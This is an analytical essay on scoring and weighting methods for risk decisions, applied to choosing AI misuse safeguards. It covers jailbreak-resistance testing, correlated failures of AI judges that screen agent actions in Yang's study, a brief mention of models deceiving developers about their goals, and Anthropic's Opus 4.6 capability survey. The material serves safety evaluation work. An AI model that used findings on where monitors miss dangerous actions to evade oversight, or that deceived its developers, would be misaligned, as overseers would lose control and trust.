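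Simkin and colleagues write that a single risk's exact score offers little insight and that the value lies in comparing risks across models. But recoding disrupts those comparisons. The formula also omits the number of people a hazard would harm, because severity consists of duration and speed of onset. Their assessment template gives disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of the published levels can produce; the nearest possible score is 48. The 49 may be a placeholder.

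*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a more careful scheme. It defines six levels of severity by deaths, financial damage and other harms, and nine levels of likelihood by odds, most of them a factor of ten apart. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The table still puts the rare disaster and the likelier accident in the wrong order. A 0.9% chance of 900,000 deaths gets level 6, while an 11% chance of 900 deaths gets level 7. This happens because 0.9% falls in the same likelihood level as 0.1%, and 900,000 deaths fall in the same severity level as 40,000.

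The likelihood scale also has a gap between its two lowest levels. The second-lowest ends at 1 in 100 million and the lowest begins at 1 in a trillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance fits neither. For a global catastrophe, the risk level drops from 6 above the gap to 0 below it.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands because there isn't enough data on new AI risks for precise probabilities. They require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions, and they tell users to treat the results as one input among several. These precautions help a reader find a reversed ranking, provided the assessors wrote down their estimates as well as the levels.

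### Repairing a scale

An anchored scale ties each level to something that an assessor can observe. For resistance to circumvention, the developer could give a skilled test team the task of getting dangerous instructions out of the model and record how long it takes:

| Level | Time the test team needs to succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a day |
| 2 | A day to a week |
| 3 | A week to a month |
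| 4 | One to six months |
| 5 | No success within six months |

Two assessors who see the same test result should now give the same score. The anchors also show that the steps are unequal, since the lower ones span days and the upper ones span months. But extra time helps only if it stops more attackers. If most attackers give up after a week, the step from 4 to 5 may add little protection, and the developer still has to judge how much.

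Anchors need checking as well. Wisakanto and colleagues give rolling a double six three times in a row as an example of odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The true odds are 1 in 46,656, which belongs two levels lower on their scale.

When evidence comes in real units, it's better to keep them. The developer can record delivery time in months, and usefulness as the share of legitimate requests that get a proper answer. If these numbers have to become scores, a stated formula can preserve the distances between them, as it did for the toaster prices. Risks can stay in real units too, even when the estimates are rough. Suppose experts put the rare disaster at a 0.3% to 3% chance of 100,000 to 2 million deaths, and the likelier accident at a 5% to 20% chance of 500 to 1,200 deaths. The expected deaths are then 300 to 60,000 for the disaster and 25 to 240 for the accident. The ranges are wide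 but don't overlap, so the disaster ranks first.

If an organisation needs bands for communication, it can label them by their actual size. Sutherland and colleagues describe the UK's National Risk Register as having likelihood bands that are each five times the one below. They found that people understood a matrix better when its labels grew in the same way, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, than when the labels ran from 1 to 5.

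If the scores remain ordinal, the developer can try several ways of coding the levels as numbers, preferably chosen before anyone sees the totals. If one design scores at least as high as its rivals on every criterion, no coding that keeps the order can put a rival ahead. None of the safeguards scores that well. Data removal wins if the steps between levels double towards the top, but verified access wins by 14.2 to 13.0 if they halve, with the levels coded 1, 9, 13, 15 and 16. The developer therefore needs to find out how much more misuse a design at level 5 for resistance would prevent than one at level 4, and whether that is worth more than the step from 3 to 4 on risk reduction.

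## Choosing the weights

A criterion's weight is the value of moving from the bottom to the top of its scale, relative to the same move on the other criteria. It doesn't measure the criterion's general importance. The trade-offs that weights set between criteria therefore depend on the range of each scale.

The difference matters when the options hardly vary on an important criterion. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of buying a family car. Safety may be the buyer's main concern, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it can't help the buyer choose and should get a low weight. Parnell and Trainor (2009) say that many analysts who don't know the mathematical theory set weights by importance alone.

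*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives an example in which rescaling lets a small price difference decide the choice of a car. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900, and the Accord is the best car on everything except price. The buyer then rescales each criterion so that the best car gets 10 and the worst gets 0. The $200 between the Accord and the Cavalier becomes a difference of 10 points, and the Cavalier wins with 7.0 against 3.0 for the Accord (the article has 0.3, a misprint). If the buyer cuts the weight on price to 0.18 to reflect how little the prices differ, the Accord wins by about 8.2 to 1.8.

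It is easy to make the same mistake with the safeguards table. Its weights apply to scales that run from 1 to 5. Suppose the developer rescales each criterion so that the best design gets 100 and the worst gets 0, but keeps the weights. Verified access then scores 72, filters 60 and data removal 45, so data removal drops from a close second to a distant last. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* makes the general point that, with fixed weights, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales.

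### Swing weighting step by step

Swing weighting avoids this mistake by asking about the range directly. The developer could apply it to the three designs as follows, with invented answers:

1. List the worst and best levels on offer. Resistance to circumvention runs from 2 to 5, risk reduction from 3 to 4, speed from 1 to 5 and usefulness from 2 to 4.
2. Imagine a design with the worst level on everything, and choose the criterion you would most like to raise to its best level. Suppose this is resistance. Give that improvement 100 points.
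3. Compare each of the other improvements with the first. If raising risk reduction from 3 to 4 is worth half as much, give it 50. Suppose speed gets 30 and usefulness 20.
4. Divide by the total of 200. The weights are 0.5 for resistance, 0.25 for risk reduction, 0.15 for speed and 0.1 for usefulness.

With scores rescaled to a 0–100 range and equal steps between levels, verified access totals 66, data removal 55 and filters 50. Risk reduction is the purpose of the exercise, but it gets only a quarter of the weight because the designs differ on it by one level.

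The developer can also check the points against its own preferences. Speed and usefulness together have 50 points, the same as risk reduction, so the developer should be equally happy to improve those two or risk reduction alone. If it clearly prefers one option, some of the points are wrong.

Monat objects that people don't naturally think about importance this way. He would fix the ends of each scale by what the decision-maker considers very good and very bad, regardless of the options, and then use ordinary importance weights. A new option then rarely changes the scale, but someone still has to choose the ends, and the weights make sense only for those ends.

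### Three sets of weights, three winners

Even people who understand the scales can disagree about the weights. The original 1-to-5 scores give a different winner under each of these sets:

| Weights (risk reduction, resistance, usefulness, speed) | Filters | Verified access | Data removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | **3.75** | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.3 | **3.7** | 3.6 |
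| 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 | **4.0** |

A reasonable person could defend any of the three sets of weights. Someone who expects determined attackers might put 0.6 on resistance, while someone who thinks the danger is immediate would want more weight on speed. A developer that reports only one row has made the decision by choosing that row's weights.

### When equal weights work

Equal weights may seem a neutral choice, and there is well-known evidence in their favour. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compares several ways of predicting outcomes such as grades and psychiatric diagnoses. In one study, Dawes used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict how well the faculty would later rate 111 graduate students. The equally weighted sum correlated at 0.48 with the faculty's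 ratings. Weights fitted to half the students correlated at 0.38 when he tested them on new cases. The admissions committee's own ratings, available for 23 of the students, correlated at 0.19.

Fitted weights sometimes predicted better than equal weights. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients, predictions made with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. But in general, moderate errors in the weights reduced accuracy only slightly.

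The reason is that different weighted sums often rank people in much the same order. Take two criteria, X and Y, with the same spread and a correlation of r. One assessor counts Y double and another counts X double. The correlation between their totals is:

Correlation of (X + 2Y) with (2X + Y) = (4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

If X and Y are unrelated, the correlation between the two assessors' totals is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. If X and Y tend to rise together, with r = 0.5, the correlation is 0.93, and the choice of weights matters even less. But at r = −0.8 it falls to zero, so one assessor's totals don't help predict the other's.

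Dawes notes that his result seems to hold as long as the criteria aren't negatively correlated. In the safeguards table, resistance and speed have a correlation of −0.98, because the designs that are harder to circumvent take longer to deliver. For a correlation this negative, the formula gives −0.85, so the two assessors would rank the options in nearly opposite orders. Criteria are often negatively correlated across a shortlist, since people tend to discard options that are worse on everything before they start scoring.

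Dawes could also compare most of his predictions with an outcome, such as a later grade or diagnosis. No such outcome can show that the developer should have given usefulness a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.1, because the weight expresses how much protection the developer is willing to give up for usefulness.

One of Dawes's cases is closer to this kind of decision. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to change their ammunition, and opponents said the new bullets would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and ballistics experts how each bullet performed. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights for stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to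 injure them, and the city council accepted it.

That bullet was better than the standard one under any sensible weights. But for eight of the bullets, any rival that did better on effectiveness or harm did worse on the other, and the choice among those eight depended on the weights. Equal weighting in effect gave harm two-thirds of the weight, because the scores for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated.

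### How the question changes the answer

People's weights also depend on how someone asks for them. The best-documented problem is that people adjust their weights too little when the range of the options changes. If the gap between the cheapest and most expensive options halves, the weight on cost should halve relative to the other weights. Monat collected experimental results on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. The average was 0.34 in von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). In Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), it was 0.12 when people rated importance directly and 0.62 when they used swing weights.

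Swing weighting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Monat's car example, an adjustment of 0.62 would still leave the Cavalier ahead of the Accord, 5.07 to 4.94.

The choice of weighting method can change the winner too. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) had 407 people, mostly students, compare three jobs they might realistically consider. Each participant chose two to five criteria and weighted them by five methods. The top-ranked job changed with the method for 31% of participants, and some part of the ranking changed for 44%.

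Much of the variation came from the numbers each method led people to use. In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare criteria in pairs and choose phrases such as "strongly more important", each of which stands for a ratio. With the usual ratios of 1 to 9, participants' top criterion came out nearly four times as important as their second. When the same people used swing weighting, the ratio was below 1.5. For other participants, most of the phrases stood for smaller ratios, so "strongly more important" meant 2.33 instead of 5. They chose each phrase about as often as the first group did, but the average ratio between their top two criteria fell to between 2.2 and 2.4. Under swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may be using the numbers only to rank the criteria.

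A third method, the tradeoff procedure, derives weights from how much of one criterion people would exchange for another. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested it on 336 people choosing an apartment. Rents ran from €600 to €1,500 and commutes from 5 to 15 kilometres. Suppose someone thinks that cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,050 is worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. The €450 cut is half the range of rents, so if every euro counts the same, the commute gets half the weight of rent. But people who start at €1,500 and adjust downward may stop too soon. If they answered €1,150 instead, the commute would get only 0.39 times the weight of rent.

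Sun and colleagues had the same participants make these exchanges against their most important criterion and against their least important one. The choice of reference criterion significantly affected the weights, and combining both sets of answers reduced the bias.

Dividing a criterion into parts can also raise its weight. For *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by between three and six criteria. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight, whichever weighting technique people used. If the safeguards table listed usefulness to vaccine researchers, to hospitals and to students separately, the three would probably get more weight between them than "usefulness kept" does now. In an experiment on choosing a school, Islam and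 Biswal found that this effect could change the ranking of the options. Splitting also raises a criterion's weight in formulas that weight every group equally. If SaferAI divided governance, one of the four equal groups in its scorecard, into two groups, governance would rise from 25% of the total to 40%.

Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical choices. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) looked for similar patterns in 61 real environmental and energy cases. They concluded that the structure of the list could substantially influence the weights, but found no evidence of a general tendency to make all the weights equal. Warnings do not reliably prevent the splitting effect, which has appeared even among people told to avoid it.

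### Testing the weights

The simplest test is to find the weights at which the winner changes. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, in which scores, weights or methods are changed within reasonable bounds to see whether the decision changes. In the safeguards example, we can vary the weight on resistance while keeping the other three weights in their original proportions of 4 to 1 to 1. Filters win when the resistance weight is below 0.25, verified access wins between 0.25 and about 0.45, and data removal wins above that. The original weight of 0.4 is close to the upper boundary, so anyone reporting that verified access "scored highest" should also state that boundary.

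Varying one weight can miss combinations that matter, so the developer should also search the whole set of weights that people find acceptable. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes methods in which people give a range for each weight and narrow the ranges until one option beats the others under every set of weights still allowed. Suppose everyone accepts that risk reduction and resistance should each have a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, and that usefulness and speed should have at most 0.1 each. Verified access then beats filters by at least 0.2 under every permitted set of weights, so the developer can drop filters before anyone agrees on exact numbers. Either of the other two designs can still win, with verified access leading by up to 0.3 or data removal by up to 0.2, depending on the weights.

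It also helps to ask stakeholders for their weights separately and to publish the individual results. Suppose a security specialist uses the weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which favour data removal, and a product manager uses 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which favour filters. Averaging their weights puts verified access first, with 3.55 against 3.5 for data removal and 3.35 for filters. Both rank verified access second, so it may be a good compromise, but a reader who saw only the average would think they agreed. Pöyhönen warns that averages can be "nobody's opinions". Of the 61 cases that Marttunen and colleagues studied, only 12 showed individual weights.

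The last safeguard is to fix the weights before anyone sees the totals. In the UK guide, the group agrees on the weights before calculating the totals. The guide also recommends checking that the resulting order matches the group's expectations. This check can catch typing errors, but it can also give people an excuse to adjust the weights until their favourite wins. The developer can guard against this while still allowing corrections by keeping the original weights and recording the reason for every change.

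Swing weighting makes it harder to keep the designs' scores secret from the people choosing the weights, because they need to know the range of performance on each criterion before they can weight it. A facilitator can show them the best and worst levels without revealing which designs reached them.

### When reasonable weights disagree

If acceptable weights still produce different winners, the rubric hasn't settled the choice, and more averaging won't either. The developer should first find out whether people disagree about facts or about values. Two people may weight speed differently only because one expects an attack this year and the other doesn't. Evidence might resolve that disagreement about risk.

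If the disagreement is about values, the developer can restate it as a choice between real outcomes. After ruling out filters, it has to decide whether greater resistance to circumvention and somewhat more usefulness are worth a longer wait and a smaller reduction in risk. It can also look for an option that eases the conflict, such as verified access while it retrains the model. If there is none, the person accountable for the decision should choose and give the reasons, and the record should include the weights that would have favoured the other design.

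## Combining the scores into a total

Whatever the weights, a weighted sum lets an option make up for weakness on one criterion with strength on another. Decision analysts call this compensation. With equal weights, filters came first among the three safeguards because their 5 for speed made up for their 2 for resistance to circumvention. A weighted sum treats all such trades alike, though only some are sensible. A developer might reasonably wait another month for a design that turns away fewer legitimate customers, but early delivery can't make up for a safeguard that most attackers can beat.

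### When adding is justified

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, gives mutual preferential independence as the main condition for adding scores. This means that the trade-offs people accept within any group of criteria don't depend on the levels of the other criteria.

The developer can test this condition by asking how much usefulness it would give up to deliver a safeguard one level sooner. Early delivery may be worth a lot if the safeguard scores 5 for resistance, because it prevents real misuse, but it achieves almost nothing if the safeguard scores 1. The trade-off between usefulness and speed therefore depends on resistance, so the condition fails. No choice of weights or recoding of the levels will make a sum rank every possible design correctly.

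Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that some way of scoring each criterion will put the totals in the right order. If the scores are also meant to show how strongly people prefer one level to another, a second condition must also hold, which is that the value of a step on one criterion doesn't depend on the levels of the others. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some published applications justify adding scores by the first condition and don't mention the second.

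Risk reduction and resistance fail the second condition. Suppose a filter stops 90% of misuse when it works as intended, but half of attackers get round it, so it stops 45% of misuse overall. Raising the 90% to 100% would stop another 5% of misuse, whereas the same improvement would stop another 10% if nobody could get round the filter.

The course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* call an additive formula a useful first approximation for complex problems. That seems fair when every option is at least adequate on every criterion. The approximation is worst when an option scores very low on something essential, which is often the case that matters most for safety.

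### Floors, lowest scores and products

Other rules limit compensation in different ways. The table applies four rules to the original scores, with equal weights wherever a rule uses weights.

| Rule | Filters | Verified access | Data removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | **3.75** | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| Weighted sum with a floor of 3 on resistance | ruled out | **3.25** | 3.0 |
| Lowest score | **2** | **2** | 1 |
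| Weighted product | **3.56** | 3.13 | 2.59 |

A floor is a minimum score that a design must reach on one criterion, however well it does on the others. A floor of 3 on resistance rules out filters, which had ranked first, and puts verified access in first place. A weighted sum would need an extreme weight to give the same guarantee. For a design with a 3 for resistance and 1s for everything else to beat one with a 2 for resistance and 5s for everything else, resistance would need more than 80% of the weight, and the other criteria would then hardly count. A floor also makes the developer say openly what it won't accept.

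The drawback of floors is that a small difference in test results can rule out a design. On the anchored scale for resistance, a design that a test team beats in six days scores 2 and one that lasts eight days scores 3, so with a floor of 3 only the second would pass. Several floors together may also rule out every design. If the developer required at least a 3 on all four criteria, filters would fail on resistance, verified access on usefulness and data removal on speed. All three designs may in fact be inadequate, but it may also be that somebody set floors for criteria where a low score is merely inconvenient.

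A worst-score rule uses each option's lowest score as its total. It suits a system whose parts all have to work, such as an alarm that needs both a detector and a person to respond. It works badly here because it ignores every other score and treats a 1 for speed as worse than a 2 for resistance. If the developer applied it only to risk reduction and resistance, verified access would get 4, data removal 3 and filters 2. That would be more sensible, but it would still treat a 3 on one criterion as equal to a 3 on the other.

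In a weighted product, assessors raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Low scores reduce the total more than they do in a weighted sum. With the original weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, verified access's lead over data removal grows from 0.1 to about 0.33. But multiplication requires a scale with a true zero. If the developer coded the five levels as 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, every weighted sum would fall by exactly 1 and the order would stay the same. Data removal's product, however, would drop to zero because its speed score would be 0.

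Thomas Saaty, who developed the analytic hierarchy process, objects to multiplication for another reason. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2009), Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker point out that a low score on a minor criterion can produce a larger number than a high score on a major one. For example, 0.3 to the power 0.1 is about 0.89, while 0.6 to the power 0.9 is about 0.63. This objection is weak, because multiplying by a factor close to 1 barely changes the total. Their better objection is that multiplication gives wrong answers for quantities that add up. A project with costs of £1 million and £9 million costs more than one with two costs of £4 million, but the products are 9 and 16, so the cheaper project looks more expensive.

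Whether to add or multiply should therefore depend on how the quantities combine in the world. Costs add up, but the share of misuse that a safeguard covers multiplies, at least roughly, with the share of attackers it withstands. For those two shares, it is better to multiply the estimated percentages than scores out of five.

### Outranking methods

Outranking methods compare options in pairs and often produce no total. In a simple version, one option outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the weight and isn't much worse on any criterion where the assessors have set a veto.

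Suppose the developer keeps the original weights and requires 70% of the weight for one option to outrank another. Verified access outranks filters with 80%, because it equals them on risk reduction and beats them on resistance. Verified access and data removal each get 50% against the other, so neither outranks the other. That seems to describe the evidence better than a lead of 0.1. The veto matters if the weights are equal. Filters would then have 75% of the weight against data removal, but a veto at three levels would stop them from outranking it because they are three levels behind on resistance.

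Outranking methods don't require equal steps between levels, although the veto assumes that a three-level gap is meaningful. Somebody also has to choose their thresholds, and they may not produce a winner. Their rankings can be unstable. In *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2018), Aires and Ferreira describe Wang and Triantaphyllou's tests of two methods from ELECTRE, the best-known outranking family. In six of ten real cases, the top option changed when the researchers replaced a losing option with a worse one. In nine of the ten, the rankings violated transitivity, the principle that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C.

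Figueira and Roy replied that this is a weakness only for people who insist in advance that preferences must be transitive. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to show where a comparison is unclear, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to build one of the designs when each loses to another.

### Why scores for safety layers don't add

All these rules assume that the developer will choose one option. In practice, developers usually combine safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent and overlapping layers so that others still work when one fails. The value of this approach, known as defence in depth, depends on how often the layers fail together:

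Share of attacks that pass both layers = share that pass the first × share of those that also pass the second

Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second layer stops 90% of the attacks that get past the first, and the pair misses 1% overall. If their failures overlap so much that the second layer stops only 20% of those attacks, the pair misses 8%. The layers' individual scores are the same in both cases.

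Adding layers widens the gap. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The test used 174 fixed rules and four AI models acting as judges. The safeguards were supposed to block 560 of the 1,119 sample actions.

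| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A rubric that scored these layers one at a time would rank the two judges above the rules. Picking the two highest-scoring layers would then give a pair that misses four times as many dangerous actions as the rules combined with one judge.

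Yang also converts joint misses into an equivalent number of independent layers. When both layers have the same miss rate, that number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the individual rate. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the invented pair that misses 8% is equivalent to 1.1. Using judges from different companies brought no clear improvement where the records reliably showed which model had answered.

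Improving one layer's score may not improve the combined system. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no dangerous action that would have got past both the original rules and a set of three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but it caught a few that sets of three judges had missed.

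How referrals were scored also mattered. One judge often referred dangerous actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The first figure is appropriate only if someone is available to review the referrals.

Yang's results come from a fixed set of actions, so they don't show how the layers would fare against an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. The sample was also too small to establish that the rules and judges fail independently. On another team's cases, every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, and the failures of paired rules and judges were about midway between independent and completely shared. Developers should repeat the measurement when they upgrade a layer, because a good result may not last. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which the errors of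 different models became more correlated as the models became more capable.

The same reasoning applies to research strategy. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as deception, where a model pretends to share its developers' goals. By a simple count, debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, is among the worst, because it clearly avoids failure in only one condition. Training a model on another model's feedback also scores one. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, scores five. Adding AI feedback to representation engineering covers no new conditions, but adding debate covers deception and leaves only dangerous generalisation from training.

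The two researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it is unclear whether debate works in practice. Counting the problems that a pair covers can also mislead, because one of the seven is that developers may be unwilling to pay for an expensive technique. By the same count, representation engineering and Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain things without pursuing goals, would together avoid all seven, even though pairing an expensive technique with a cheap one doesn't reduce its cost.

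For the three safeguards, the developer should treat each combination as an option of its own. Three designs give seven possibilities: three single designs, three pairs and all three together. It then has to work out how each criterion combines:

- Misses depend on shared failures. Filters and verified access both stop working if someone steals the model, so using both gives no more protection after a theft than using one.
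- Wrongful refusals accumulate. If each of two layers blocks 5% of legitimate requests, the pair blocks between 5% and 10%. Overlap reduces this cost, although the same kind of overlap makes misses worse.
- Delivery times add if one team builds the layers in turn. If separate teams work in parallel, the slowest layer decides when the full set is ready, though the faster ones can protect the model in the meantime.

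A floor should also apply to the final combination of safeguards. As the only safeguard, filters scored below the floor of 3 on resistance, but they might still be a valuable second layer if they catch what verified access misses.

### Rank reversal

Adding a third option that nobody wants can also reverse the order of two others, which is called rank reversal. Suppose option A scores 100 and 50 on two criteria and option B scores 80 and 60. The assessor rescales each criterion so that the worst option present gets 0 and the best gets 1, then applies weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4. If the assessor then adds option C, which scores 0 and 50, B's rescaled score on the first criterion rises from 0 to 0.8, and B leads A by 0.88 to 0.6.

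| Option | Original scores | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 50 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = **0.6** | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| B | 80, 60 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = **0.88** |
| C | 0, 50 | – | 0 |

C is useless, but adding it widens the range on the first criterion from 20 points to 100. This reduces the value of A's 20-point lead over B from 0.6 to 0.12. B's lead on the second criterion is still worth 0.4, so B now beats A. Someone who wanted B to win could therefore add a hopeless proposal to the shortlist without changing any scores or weights.

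Multiplying the first criterion's weight by five relative to the other, to match its wider range, gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and A again has the higher total, 0.88 to 0.82. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes the same kind of link between rescaling and weighting for the analytic hierarchy process (AHP).

Most of the debate about rank reversal has concerned the AHP, starting with *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983). The standard version of the AHP divides the scores on each criterion by their sum, so that they add up to 1. *Resolving Rank Reversal in Consistent and Independent AHP Models* (Zhü, Cooper and Yáng, 2014) describes Belton and Gear's example, in which option B ranked above option A until an exact copy of B was added to the list, and then A ranked first.

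A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose A scores 1 and 3, B scores 4 and 1, and the criteria have equal weights. On the first criterion, A gets 1/5 and B gets 4/5. On the second, A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4. B wins by 0.525 to 0.475. Adding an identical copy of B reduces B's share of the first criterion from 4/5 to 4/9, and A now wins by 0.356 to 0.322.

Belton and Gear suggested dividing by the highest score instead of the sum, so that adding a copy of an option doesn't change the ranking. Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, answered that rankings could still reverse under this method. This can happen if a new option raises the highest score. For example, if an option scoring 8 and 0 joins the original A and B, A overtakes B. Belton and Gear replied that Saaty and Vargas had misunderstood the procedure, because the weights were supposed to change too. In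 this example, B stays ahead of A if the first criterion's weight doubles relative to the second's.

Saaty and colleagues also defend some reversals as reasonable. In their example, a woman choosing between two hats slightly prefers the first. If she learns that the shop has another hat identical to the first, she may buy the second to avoid meeting someone wearing the same one. For decisions where uniqueness doesn't matter, they recommend the "ideal mode", which measures each option against a fixed best one and so preserves the order.

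The hat example is convincing because the duplicate changes what the woman gets. A funder might likewise value a research project less after learning that another group is already doing it. But in the example with options A, B and C, adding C changes nothing about A or B. The dispute is therefore about whether the new option affects the value of the old ones, and assessors should have to explain how it does before they accept a reversal.

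Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called the AHP's rankings arbitrary because the method assumes that people can set the weights without reference to the options' scores. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the milder view that rank reversal doesn't invalidate the AHP but makes it necessary to identify where the method is suitable. Wang and Luo (2009), in *On rank reversal in decision analysis*, show that rank reversal also occurs in simple additive weighting, the ordinary weighted sum.

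Rankings can also reverse without a new option, when the number assigned to a verbal judgement changes. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) re-examined a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared features of a planned lunar space station in pairs. NASA counted "more important" as a ratio of 2. In an analysis of six of the features, using the same astronaut judgements throughout, trash removal ranked above a room table at that ratio but below it at ratios of 4 or more. When Mazurek and Calvo took the geometric mean of each feature's ratios instead of using the AHP's standard calculation, the two features tied whatever value "more important" was given.

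Assessors can check for reversals in a few minutes by removing each losing option in turn, adding a copy of the winner, and adding an option that is worst on every criterion, recalculating each time. If the leading options change places, the scores depend on which other options are on the list. The simplest repair is Monat's, which is to fix the ends of every scale without reference to the options, for example at 0 and 24 months for delivery time.

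## Getting scores from people and from AI models

The calculations so far take the scores as given, but someone has to assign them. In the safeguards example, verified access leads data removal by 3.7 to 3.6, and an assessor gave verified access a 4 for resistance to circumvention. If a colleague gave it a 3 instead, its total would fall to 3.3 and data removal would win. Before relying on the 4, the developer needs to know whether another assessor would give the same score and whether that score is accurate.

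### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which another scorer, or the same scorer on another day, would give the same score. Validity is the degree to which the score measures what it is meant to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, two assessors who rate a filter by counting the requests it blocks will give it the same score, even if most of those requests were harmless. But if scores for the same option vary at random from scorer to scorer, no single score can be a good measure of that option.

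A simple measure of reliability is percentage agreement on pairs. Take every pair of options that both scorers have put in order, leave out ties, and calculate:

Agreement = pairs put in the same order ÷ all pairs that both scorers put in order

Suppose one assessor ranks verified access first, data removal second and filters third, and another swaps the top two. They agree on two of the three pairs, or 67%. Two people guessing would agree on about half the pairs, so the baseline is 50%. For yes-or-no verdicts, the baseline is higher when one answer is more common. If two reviewers each label a random 90% of models safe, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

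Validity is harder to check because it requires some evidence of the outcome. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared AI models' answers to medical questions and picked the ones they preferred, without knowing which model wrote them. They also rated answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. Models that ranked high on preference could still have substantial rates of clinically meaningful failures. Surface features of the answers explained slightly more of the preferences than differences in safety did. The clinicians' preferences were a poor guide to which model was safe, even though the clinicians were experts.

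### The Opus 4.6 survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, it would have crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic had automated tests of research ability, but the model scored too high on most of them for the results to help rule that ability out. In one test, it sped up code for AI chips 427-fold, exceeding the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether modest improvements to the software and tools around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

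Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the first answers from the model's system card, the safety report Anthropic published when it released the model. Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

| | Unlikely within three months | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
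|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had some reason to check, because several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company said that all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also acknowledged that the model was in a "gray zone" where the ability was hard to rule out.

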